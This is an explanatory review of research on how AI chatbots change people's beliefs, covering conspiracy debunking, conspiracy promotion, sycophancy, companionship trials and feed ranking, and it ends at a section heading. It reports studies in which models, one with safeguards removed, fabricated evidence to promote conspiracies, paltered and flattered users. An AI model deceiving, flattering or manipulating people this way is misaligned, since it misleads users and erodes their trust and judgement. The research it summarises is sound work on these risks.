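People might have changed their minds in 2024 because of the evidence, the AI's apparent neutrality, the friendly conversation or the length of the AI's replies. Part of the effect could also have come from how the researchers measured belief. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested these explanations by changing one feature at a time. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4.

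| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the chat is a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Rated statement omits the participant's evidence | 13.3 |
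| First rating comes before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |

Only the version without evidence or reasoning was clearly weaker than the standard one. In this version, the AI still said the theory was false but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The 3.8-point fall in belief may overstate this version's effect, because the first experiment had no control group and belief in the second experiment's control group fell by 1.4 points.

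The instruction removed facts, sources and reasoning at once, so the experiment can't show which matters most. Most people whose belief had fallen said that facts, evidence and logic had persuaded them, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. People don't always know why they changed their minds, but here their explanations match the experimental result.

In *Just the Facts*, asking the AI for short replies cut its output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and its claims from about 26 to 18, with no detectable loss of effect. This could be consistent with the evidence that more claims persuade more. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI from 37 claims to 12, its persuasive effect fell by only 4.2 points, so a cut from 26 to 18 might reduce it by a point or two, too little for *Just the Facts* to detect reliably.

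An AI also does not seem to need to appear neutral to reduce conspiracy beliefs. Participants in the 2024 study believed they were talking with a neutral AI, but the effect was about as large when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate or warned people of the AI's purpose. Belief also fell in a 955-person experiment by Boissin, Costello and colleagues (*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 2025), whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point on a seven-point scale of trust in AI was associated with a further 2.1-point reduction in belief, but belief fell by 10.7 points even among people with fairly low trust.

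The team gave some participants in the second experiment a single message from the AI instead of a conversation, to test whether the conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message and by 14.6 after the dialogue. The message's estimated effect was 79% of the dialogue's (95% interval 58% to 101%), after subtracting the change in the control group and adjusting for initial belief. The AI wrote each message for one participant's theory, so this result doesn't show that a standard leaflet would work as well.

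The last two rows of the table report tests of whether the fall in belief is partly an artefact of measurement. In the standard procedure, participants write out their evidence just before the first rating, which might expose gaps in their understanding and distort that rating. The statement they rate also often includes that evidence. Someone who believes the moon landings were faked because the flag seemed to wave might learn about the rod that held it out and lower their rating of a statement that mentions the flag, while believing in the hoax as firmly as before.

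Neither check detectably reduced the effect. The 95% interval for changing the question order includes a reduction of up to 4.9 points, so an artefact could still account for a substantial part of the measured change. For each version, the team estimates a probability of at least 97% that it kept at least half of the standard effect.

### Arguing for the conspiracy

In all of these experiments the AI argued for the truth, so they don't show that truth has an advantage over falsehood. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans in which the AI argued for a conspiracy theory about half the time.

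Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had to rate it between 25 and 75. This matters because committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways, so comparing how far each group moves would not test the arguments fairly. The researchers then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory, and explicitly allowed it to invent evidence in either case. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories as false and only 2% as true.

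The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had been given extra training to remove its safeguards. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The difference in size between these two effects could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o and found similar effects, with belief falling by 12.9 points and rising by 11.9. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the ordinary model argued for the conspiracy in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to.

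The experiments had no control group that chatted about something unrelated. Random assignment therefore establishes the gap between the two groups, about 26 points in the first experiment, but estimating how much the conversations moved each group requires assuming that beliefs would otherwise have stayed the same. This assumption is reasonable because beliefs barely changed in earlier control groups, but a drift of even a point or two would be enough to change which group the conversations seem to have moved slightly more.

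The averages were equal, but large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The AI seems to have convinced many people that a conspiracy theory might have some truth to it, and persuaded a smaller number to abandon one almost completely. The team noticed this pattern after the fact in the first experiment, but found it again in the fourth.

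Participants thought more highly of the AI when it promoted the conspiracy. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84), said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. One likely reason is that participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the AI that argued for the theory was agreeing with them. Ratings of bias were about the same in both groups, which suggests that people could not tell when the AI was misleading them.

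In the pooled data from all four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. Political identification, age and religiosity made no reliable difference.

### Requiring accurate claims

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Arguing against the conspiracy theory still reduced belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for it now raised belief by only 4.6 points. The share of false claims in its arguments for the conspiracy fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

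The comparison with the unrestricted model is weaker than a randomised one because the second and third experiments recruited people separately. The average age was 59 in one and 48 in the other. But a difference between the samples should also have changed the effect of arguing against the theory, and that effect stayed about the same.

The instruction reduced the AI's effect in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the AI did not argue for the conspiracy theory as it had been told to, and belief fell by 14.4 points. It often began by laying out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. In the remaining conversations, the AI did argue for the theory but had only 64% of the unrestricted model's effect. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute the overall drop in persuasion largely to the conversations in which the AI did not argue for the theory. But their figures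 imply that the weaker effect in the other conversations mattered at least as much, since keeping 64% of an 11.9-point effect means losing more than 4 points, out of a total loss of about 7.

The AI could still mislead people with accurate claims by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context, or pairing two true statements that together imply a false conclusion. Researchers call this paltering. It is harder to detect than lying because a fact-checker who examines each claim separately will find little to object to.

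Accuracy made little difference to the effect even when the AI was free to lie. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, close to the overall averages of 13.6 and 11.9. This suggests that accurate and inaccurate claims persuade about equally well when listeners can't tell them apart. However, the evidence is only correlational, and the AI may have stayed accurate mainly when a theory had real facts to support it. The weaker effect in the third experiment is compatible with accuracy mattering little to listeners if accuracy limits what the AI can find to say.

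Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation*, showed people true and false news headlines with an AI's verdict on each, with or without an explanation. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. They also increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than a wrong verdict alone did. Explanations that did not logically support the verdict were less convincing, so people seem to notice bad reasoning better than they notice invented facts.

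AI systems can also become less accurate as they become more persuasive, even when nobody asks them to deceive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, the published version of the large British study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) checked 466,769 claims that the chatbots had made about political issues. The prompts and training methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This doesn't show that false claims are more persuasive, because a model pushed to produce more facts may run out of good ones and start using doubtful ones.

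### Models that refuse

A developer could also build the restriction into the model, so that it would apply regardless of the chatbot operator's instructions. The fourth experiment tested four newer models with their ordinary safeguards in place. As before, the models were allowed to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the conspiracy | Tried to do so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
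| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When asked to argue for a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and declined in another 15.6%, and people ended up believing the theory less. Among the other three models, Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims and had the largest effect, although three models are too few to establish a pattern. When told to argue against the theory, these three models lowered belief by 17 to 25 points.

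GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can make a capable model that resists this kind of instruction. That protects people who use GPT-5.2 or a product built on it, but does little to stop a propagandist who can choose another model. Safeguards can also be removed, as they were from the version of GPT-4o in the first experiment.

### Correcting the record

The researchers could not ethically leave participants with beliefs that the AI had talked them into. They told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI might have used false information. A second AI, which had the full transcript, then rebutted the false claims.

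One participant began 49% confident that the government was spreading chemtrails to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction. Average belief also rose, then fell below its starting level, but the changes were smaller. The correction lowered average belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below where it started, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below.

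Belief ended below its starting point, which suggests that the correction did more than undo the effect of the earlier conversation. It probably also worked as a debunking, like those in the 2024 experiments. Every misled participant received both the warning and the rebuttal, so how much each contributed is unclear.

The conditions for correction were also close to ideal. The correction came within minutes, from an AI with access to the false claims the person had read, and participants had to sit through it to finish the study. Someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot outside a study may never see a rebuttal, or may see one months later that addresses different claims. Warnings given beforehand don't require knowing what the chatbot will say, and they cut persuasive effects by 48% in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*.

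### What people would share

False beliefs do more harm if people pass them on. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it, but they did not publish anything. Five LLMs scored each post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it), without information about which conversation the participant had had. Their scores agreed reasonably well with a human coder's.

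Here the truth did have an advantage. The researchers counted a post as shared if its author put the likelihood of sharing it above 50. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of participants who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After the AI argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 8.5 with Grok 4 and 4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro, none of them statistically significant increases. When the models followed their instructions, arguing against the theory shifted what participants would post about three times as much as arguing for it.

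Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised belief at least as much as they lowered it, so the size of the belief change alone can't explain the difference. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. The difference was just as large among people whose belief had not moved in the AI's direction. Some of them may still have found the theory plausible but learned enough about the case against it to expect others to dispute it if they posted it.

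The researchers also argue that the gap makes it less likely that participants were merely trying to please them, since anyone who raised their belief rating for that reason should also have written a more favourable post. This reasoning is plausible but incomplete, because it is easy to tell a researcher privately that a theory now seems more likely, while writing even an imaginary public post in its favour may feel embarrassing.

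## Flattery, companionship and reliance

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI which side to take. Even without such an instruction, ChatGPT may change what a man thinks when he describes a quarrel with his sister and asks whether he was wrong to walk out. This is because language models tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users and flattering them.

Researchers who worry about sycophancy usually think that agreement makes people more confident, that confident people then see less reason to reconsider, and that people go back to the system that agreed with them. Any of these steps can fail. Someone may enjoy agreement but give it little weight, or may feel surer of a decision because the chatbot improved it.

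*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the author in 51% of cases. The human figure is zero only because of how the researchers chose the posts, and a friend who heard the same one-sided account might be more lenient than the forum.

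### Siding with the user in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns, and the model either took their side or disapproved. Afterwards, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

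| Experiment | Participants | Effect on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people could compare the reply with their own memories. Even so, the effect on willingness to repair is unlikely to be due to chance, as its 95% interval runs from −0.75 to −0.22. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author made a detectable difference to these judgements. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Writing a letter is closer to real conduct than moving a slider, though this analysis was exploratory.

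These figures show the difference between the sycophantic model and the critical one. The results would look the same if the critical model made people humbler and the sycophantic one had no effect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) also object that the design can't show how people would have judged the conflict without any AI.

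The closest thing to a replication is an additional experiment with 1,099 people in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which used a neutral AI for comparison. One conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral AI. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because blaming someone else is not the same as feeling in the right. But it gives some reason to suspect that the critical model produced part of the gap in that result.

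### Stronger opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on politics with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their view, one that questioned it, or one with no special instructions. A control group talked with a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

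The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones did the opposite. Yet participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This would make sycophancy hard for users to correct, since people rarely look for bias in a source that seems fair.

In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested facts and flattery separately. Some chatbots gave one-sided facts, while others only validated or disagreed with people. The facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. Facts also accounted for most of the effect in studies where chatbots were instructed to persuade. A chatbot could therefore harden opinions without flattery, by choosing facts that suit the user.

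It is less clear whether ordinary chatbots have this effect. Conlon and Schwardmann interpret Rathje and colleagues' results as showing that standard models did not change political attitudes, and that only models instructed to agree or disagree did. Cheng and colleagues also used an instructed model, but its rate of endorsement matched that of leading commercial systems.

The overconfidence effect has not appeared in every study either. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested for the same effect after three weeks of conversations and found a difference of 0.06 SD between sycophantic and neutral AI, which could easily be due to chance.

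### When sycophantic advice brings people together

Conlon and Schwardmann tested how ordinary and more sycophantic chatbots affect people's decisions. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking with one of the two chatbots. Most of the decisions affected their pay.

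The researchers measured the gap between the choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions. Suppose that, without AI, people inclined to be generous give a stranger $2 on average and people inclined to be stingy give $1. If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already leaned, the $1 gap should widen after a chat with the AI.

Across all the tasks, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 SD, even though 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. The more sycophantic version weakened this convergence but did not push people further apart than they would have been without AI. The team asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the gap to widen. Their forecast was a reasonable extrapolation from the chatbot's sycophancy, but it was wrong for these tasks.

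The second step in the chain seems to have failed. People became more confident that they had made the best decision, but they also moved away from their initial leaning. The chatbot's advice still contained useful information, and in tasks with a correct answer it improved accuracy by 0.12 SD. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, so only unfamiliar levels of sycophancy mislead them. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which fits this explanation, although frequent users may differ in other ways.

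The choice of comparison group might explain why these findings differ from those on quarrels. A chatbot that makes people more self-righteous than a critic does might still make them less self-righteous than thinking alone would. The kind of decision might also matter. Few people's pride depends much on an unfamiliar investment task, and any sensible adviser can tell them something new. In a quarrel, the user's self-image is at stake and the chatbot knows only what the user has told it. An experiment on real conflicts that includes a group with no AI advice would help settle this.

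Decisions about what to investigate may be more vulnerable. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule, and varied whether the chatbot's feedback tended to confirm or disconfirm their guess. Someone who sees only confirming examples can reason correctly from them and still not discover that the guess is wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the experiment as evidence that AI use may heighten confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes.

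### Whether people want it, and whether warnings help

People are also more likely to return to an AI that agrees with them. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the sycophantic model raised people's stated likelihood of using it again by 13%. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

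Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, but this does not show that competition will keep increasing it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already fairly agreeable. People may already get about as much agreement as they like. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy.

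Legislators have taken an interest in warning labels as a remedy for sycophancy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict, with either no banner or a banner showing one of three warnings. Telling people only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Telling them that it might validate them even when they were wrong reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 SD, but did not reliably change how right they felt they were or how willing they were to make amends.

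The label experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit from explicit warnings. Before collecting data, the researchers set 0.15 SD as the smallest effect of interest, and the intervals for feeling in the right include improvements of 0.19 and 0.20 SD for the two explicit warnings. Still, the result is much less encouraging than the one for literacy warnings about political chatbots, which roughly halved persuasion. Perhaps people find it easier to discount a chatbot that argues against them than one that takes their side. The experiment also doesn't test whether the original sycophancy effect replicates, because everyone in it talked with a sycophantic model.

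### Weeks of conversation

Testing whether people come to depend on a chatbot takes more than one conversation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant a format (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and a topic (personal, non-personal or free choice).

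In the trial's most striking result, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the team adjusted for their starting levels. But this comparison wasn't randomised, because participants chose how far to exceed the five minutes. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week, for example, may become lonelier and therefore talk to the chatbot more. The data are consistent with both this explanation and the chatbot causing loneliness.

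Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. Every group had a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues point out.

Even comparisons between the randomised groups need care when they adjust for daily use. With daily use held constant, the voice groups were slightly less lonely than the text group, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. But the format affected daily use, which was 4.35 minutes by text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. At six minutes a day, for example, the adjustment compares unusually keen text users with ordinary engaging-voice users, which undoes part of the randomisation.

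Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's behaviour directly. They had 2,028 British adults talk with a version of the open model Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had identified a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. If *h* stands for the model's activations and *v* for that direction, they replaced *h* with

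*h* + λ*v*.

Setting λ to 1 gave the warmest of five versions, −1 gave the coldest and 0 left the model unchanged. This let the team measure how the effects varied with the model's warmth. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political topics and whether the chatbot remembered previous sessions.

The warm versions were at first 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with a warm version reported 6.0 points more sadness when conversations ended, and by the end their intention to seek AI companionship was 5.8 points stronger. Both effects peaked at a moderate dose (λ = 0.5). The median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on the same scale, which is closer to this peak than to neutral.

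Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking", which also occurs in addiction. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will want the chatbot increasingly while liking it less. This estimate is fragile because it rests on a one-sided test with p = .025. As a behavioural measure, the researchers recorded whether participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end. Overall, 44% did, but the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average. People were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to those two studies.

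The warm versions had no detectable average effect on people's health. The effect on emotional health, which combines depression, anxiety and wellbeing, was 0.00 SD (interval −0.05 to 0.05). This narrow interval is good evidence against a sizeable average effect over four weeks, but the comparison was between warm and cold chatbots, not with having no chatbot. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics.

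The warm chatbots also made people more likely to believe that AI is conscious, although nobody, including the participants, had asked them to argue for this. After a month, users agreed more that AI seems conscious, by 11.0 points, and that it really is conscious, by 4.9 points. A single session had no detectable effect on the second belief. A model that talks about its feelings implies that it has them, which may explain the change.

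### Competing with friends, and remembering the user

In their three-week trial, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied how repeated flattery affects people's other relationships. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions, on topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

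On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic group came 0.37 points closer than the neutral group to preferring the AI over friends and family for advice. They were also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they did not spend less time with others. The team reports that the AI made people feel almost as understood as other people did, and that this statistically explained 41% of the drop in satisfaction. This explanation is less secure than the drop itself, because the researchers randomised the chatbot but not the feeling of being understood. They found no detectable effect on intellectual humility, which counts against the idea that weeks of agreement make people generally more closed-minded.

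Memory could strengthen these effects, since a chatbot that knows someone's history can tailor its flattery to them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it, or to their emotional and social health. It did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (3.0 points) and AI seem more conscious (4.5 points).

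*Tailored to you* (2026) separately tests two ways a chatbot can know its user. It randomly assigns people to a chatbot that starts fresh every session, one that remembers earlier sessions, or one that begins with personal details from a survey. The outcomes are closeness, intimate disclosure and over-reliance, including whether people accept incorrect information. The last outcome matters here because most companionship trials measure only how close people feel to a chatbot, which is different from whether they believe what it says.

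### Delusions

The most alarming reports are of people who lose touch with reality. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes a 2026 case report about a woman with no psychiatric history. She came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot, which had repeatedly validated the idea. The proposed mechanism is a more extreme form of the sycophancy chain, in which a humanlike chatbot with a memory keeps confirming a delusion that a friend might have challenged.

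These reports are serious because the harm is severe and the mechanism is plausible, but even a large number of them would not show that chatbots raise the risk of psychosis. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by 2026. If one person in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI, a billion users would include 100,000 new cases a year. Many of those people would have discussed their delusions with a chatbot, and some of the transcripts would seem to implicate the chatbot even if it had made no difference.

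The most direct trial would assign people prone to psychosis to a chatbot that affirms their delusions. No ethics board should approve it, because its purpose would be to measure how many of them become ill. Researchers studying conspiracy beliefs could rebut a false belief within minutes, but a debriefing cannot reliably end a psychotic episode. A trial in healthy volunteers would need about 235,000 people per group to detect a doubling of risk from 1 to 2 in 10,000 with the usual statistical power, and it might still harm some of them.

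Researchers could instead recruit at-risk people who already use chatbots, randomly give half of them a version that declines to affirm delusions, and test whether that half stays healthier. They could also compare hospital admissions among heavy users and non-users before and after an update that suddenly changes a chatbot's behaviour, although other events at the same time could confuse the result. Studies of medical records could compare patients with similar people who did not fall ill, but would have to account for the possibility that early symptoms lead people to use chatbots more. Experiments with healthy volunteers can test milder steps in the mechanism, such as rising certainty, and long-term monitoring could detect rare cases.

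Mathematical models can show that a spiral into delusion is possible. *The echo chamber in your pocket*, a United Nations University article, describes a model by Kartik Chandra and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere in which even a perfectly rational user can become deluded by talking with a sycophantic chatbot. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users who expect sycophancy see through it. Neither model can establish how often real users spiral, which depends on what people assume about their chatbots and whom else they talk to.

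CFG argues that small average effects are not reassuring, because a few vulnerable people may suffer serious harm that does not show up in the average. Averages can hide such harm. The trials recruited from the general population and were far too small to detect rare illnesses, so their null results offer little reassurance about people prone to psychosis. But those results are not evidence that the harm exists either.

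### Belief offloading

People can also come to rely on a chatbot for opinions without being flattered by it or attached to it. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, propose that people may hand over the work of forming beliefs to AI, much as they use a contacts list instead of remembering phone numbers. They define a belief as offloaded when a person adopts it because of the AI's output, reasons or acts on it, and continues to hold it across time and situations. They add that an offloaded belief could change other beliefs connected to it.

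Their example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, and the newcomer keeps shopping there. Eventually other people see the newcomer as part of a "posh" group, and so does the newcomer, whose own values might have led them to the cheaper Aldi.

This is a hypothesis, and the paper is conceptual rather than experimental. Other research supports parts of it. Conlon and Schwardmann showed that AI advice changes decisions with money at stake, and Costello and colleagues found that beliefs can stay changed for two months after a conversation. Neither study tracked whether a belief someone got from a chatbot later affected how they acted. CFG also cites findings that developers learning a programming language understood it less well when they let AI solve their problems than when they asked it for explanations, but this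 concerns skills rather than beliefs.

The definition may also be too broad. Someone who gave up a conspiracy theory after weighing an AI's evidence, and who now argues against the theory, would seem to meet all three conditions, even though they judged the evidence themselves. Guingrich and colleagues say offloading differs from ordinary testimony because the AI frames a belief in a way the person would not have reached alone, but a good teacher also does this.

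A better test would be whether people can defend the belief without the AI. Researchers could randomly assign participants to see either a chatbot's conclusion alone or its full reasoning on an unfamiliar issue, then ask them weeks later to justify their beliefs. They could also tell some participants that the chatbot had since changed its answer. People who had relied on the chatbot for the belief should change their minds too, without asking why its answer changed.

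## Ranked feeds, slanted answers and suggested wording

People can also change their minds without anyone arguing with or flattering them. A social media feed puts some posts ahead of others, a search engine shows an AI-written summary above its links, and an email program offers to finish a sentence. Each of these systems affects which facts and opinions a person comes across.

### How a feed ranks posts

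A chronological feed shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. An algorithmic feed can add posts from other accounts, and ranks all posts by how the person is likely to respond.

For each candidate post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The platform gives each response a weight and adds up the results. With only two kinds of response, the score would be

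score = *a* × P(like) + *b* × P(reply).

Suppose the platform sets *a*, the weight on likes, to 1 and *b*, the weight on replies, to 10. A cat photo that the user has a 20% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. An angry political post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. The political post appears first, although the user is four times as likely to like the cat photo. Most people stop scrolling long before the end, so the order largely determines what they see. Their responses then become data for the next round of predictions.

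This last step could make the system polarising even if nobody designed it to be. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describe a suspected loop in which people engage with posts that fit their politics, the algorithm responds by showing them more, and their views harden. Their own data support only part of this account, because political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

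### The 2020 election studies

The first large experiments on feed ranking were a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content.

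Despite these changes, the researchers found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Two companion experiments also found no effect on attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. One showed people less content from politically like-minded sources, and the other removed reshared posts.

Other researchers later objected that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit misinformation. The randomized comparison between the two feeds is still valid, but the algorithmic feed may not have been the usual one. If the emergency measures left it with less untrustworthy content than normal, the finding that chronological feeds contained more of it might not hold in an ordinary month. The objection makes the study weaker evidence about whether the normal algorithm would have changed anyone's politics,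 but doesn't show that it would have.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi and colleagues wrote a browser extension that could change a person's X feed without the platform's help. It intercepted the feed as it loaded and sent the posts to a language model, which checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. The extension could move any post that expressed at least four of them.

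The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. Their feeds were left unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, one experiment pushed hostile posts far down the feed, while another added more. Each experiment had its own control group with an unchanged feed. The day after the study ended, participants rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100.

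| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure, compared with control | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party (95% interval) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Both intervals for warmth come close to zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the two experiments used separate groups and found opposite effects, as we would expect if hostile posts make people colder. The effects on anger and sadness did not appear in the survey after the study, so they were probably short-lived.

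Piccardi and colleagues compare the two-point changes in warmth to about three years of rising partisan hostility in the United States. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't mean a week of reranking would undo three years of hostility. Nobody knows whether the effect would last or whether a second week would add to it.

The study also measured engagement, which platforms might lose by removing hostile posts. None of the differences in visits, reposts or likes was statistically significant. However, people who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group. The study was too small to rule out a real difference of that size, which would matter a great deal to a company that earns money from engagement.

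### Switching X's algorithm on and off

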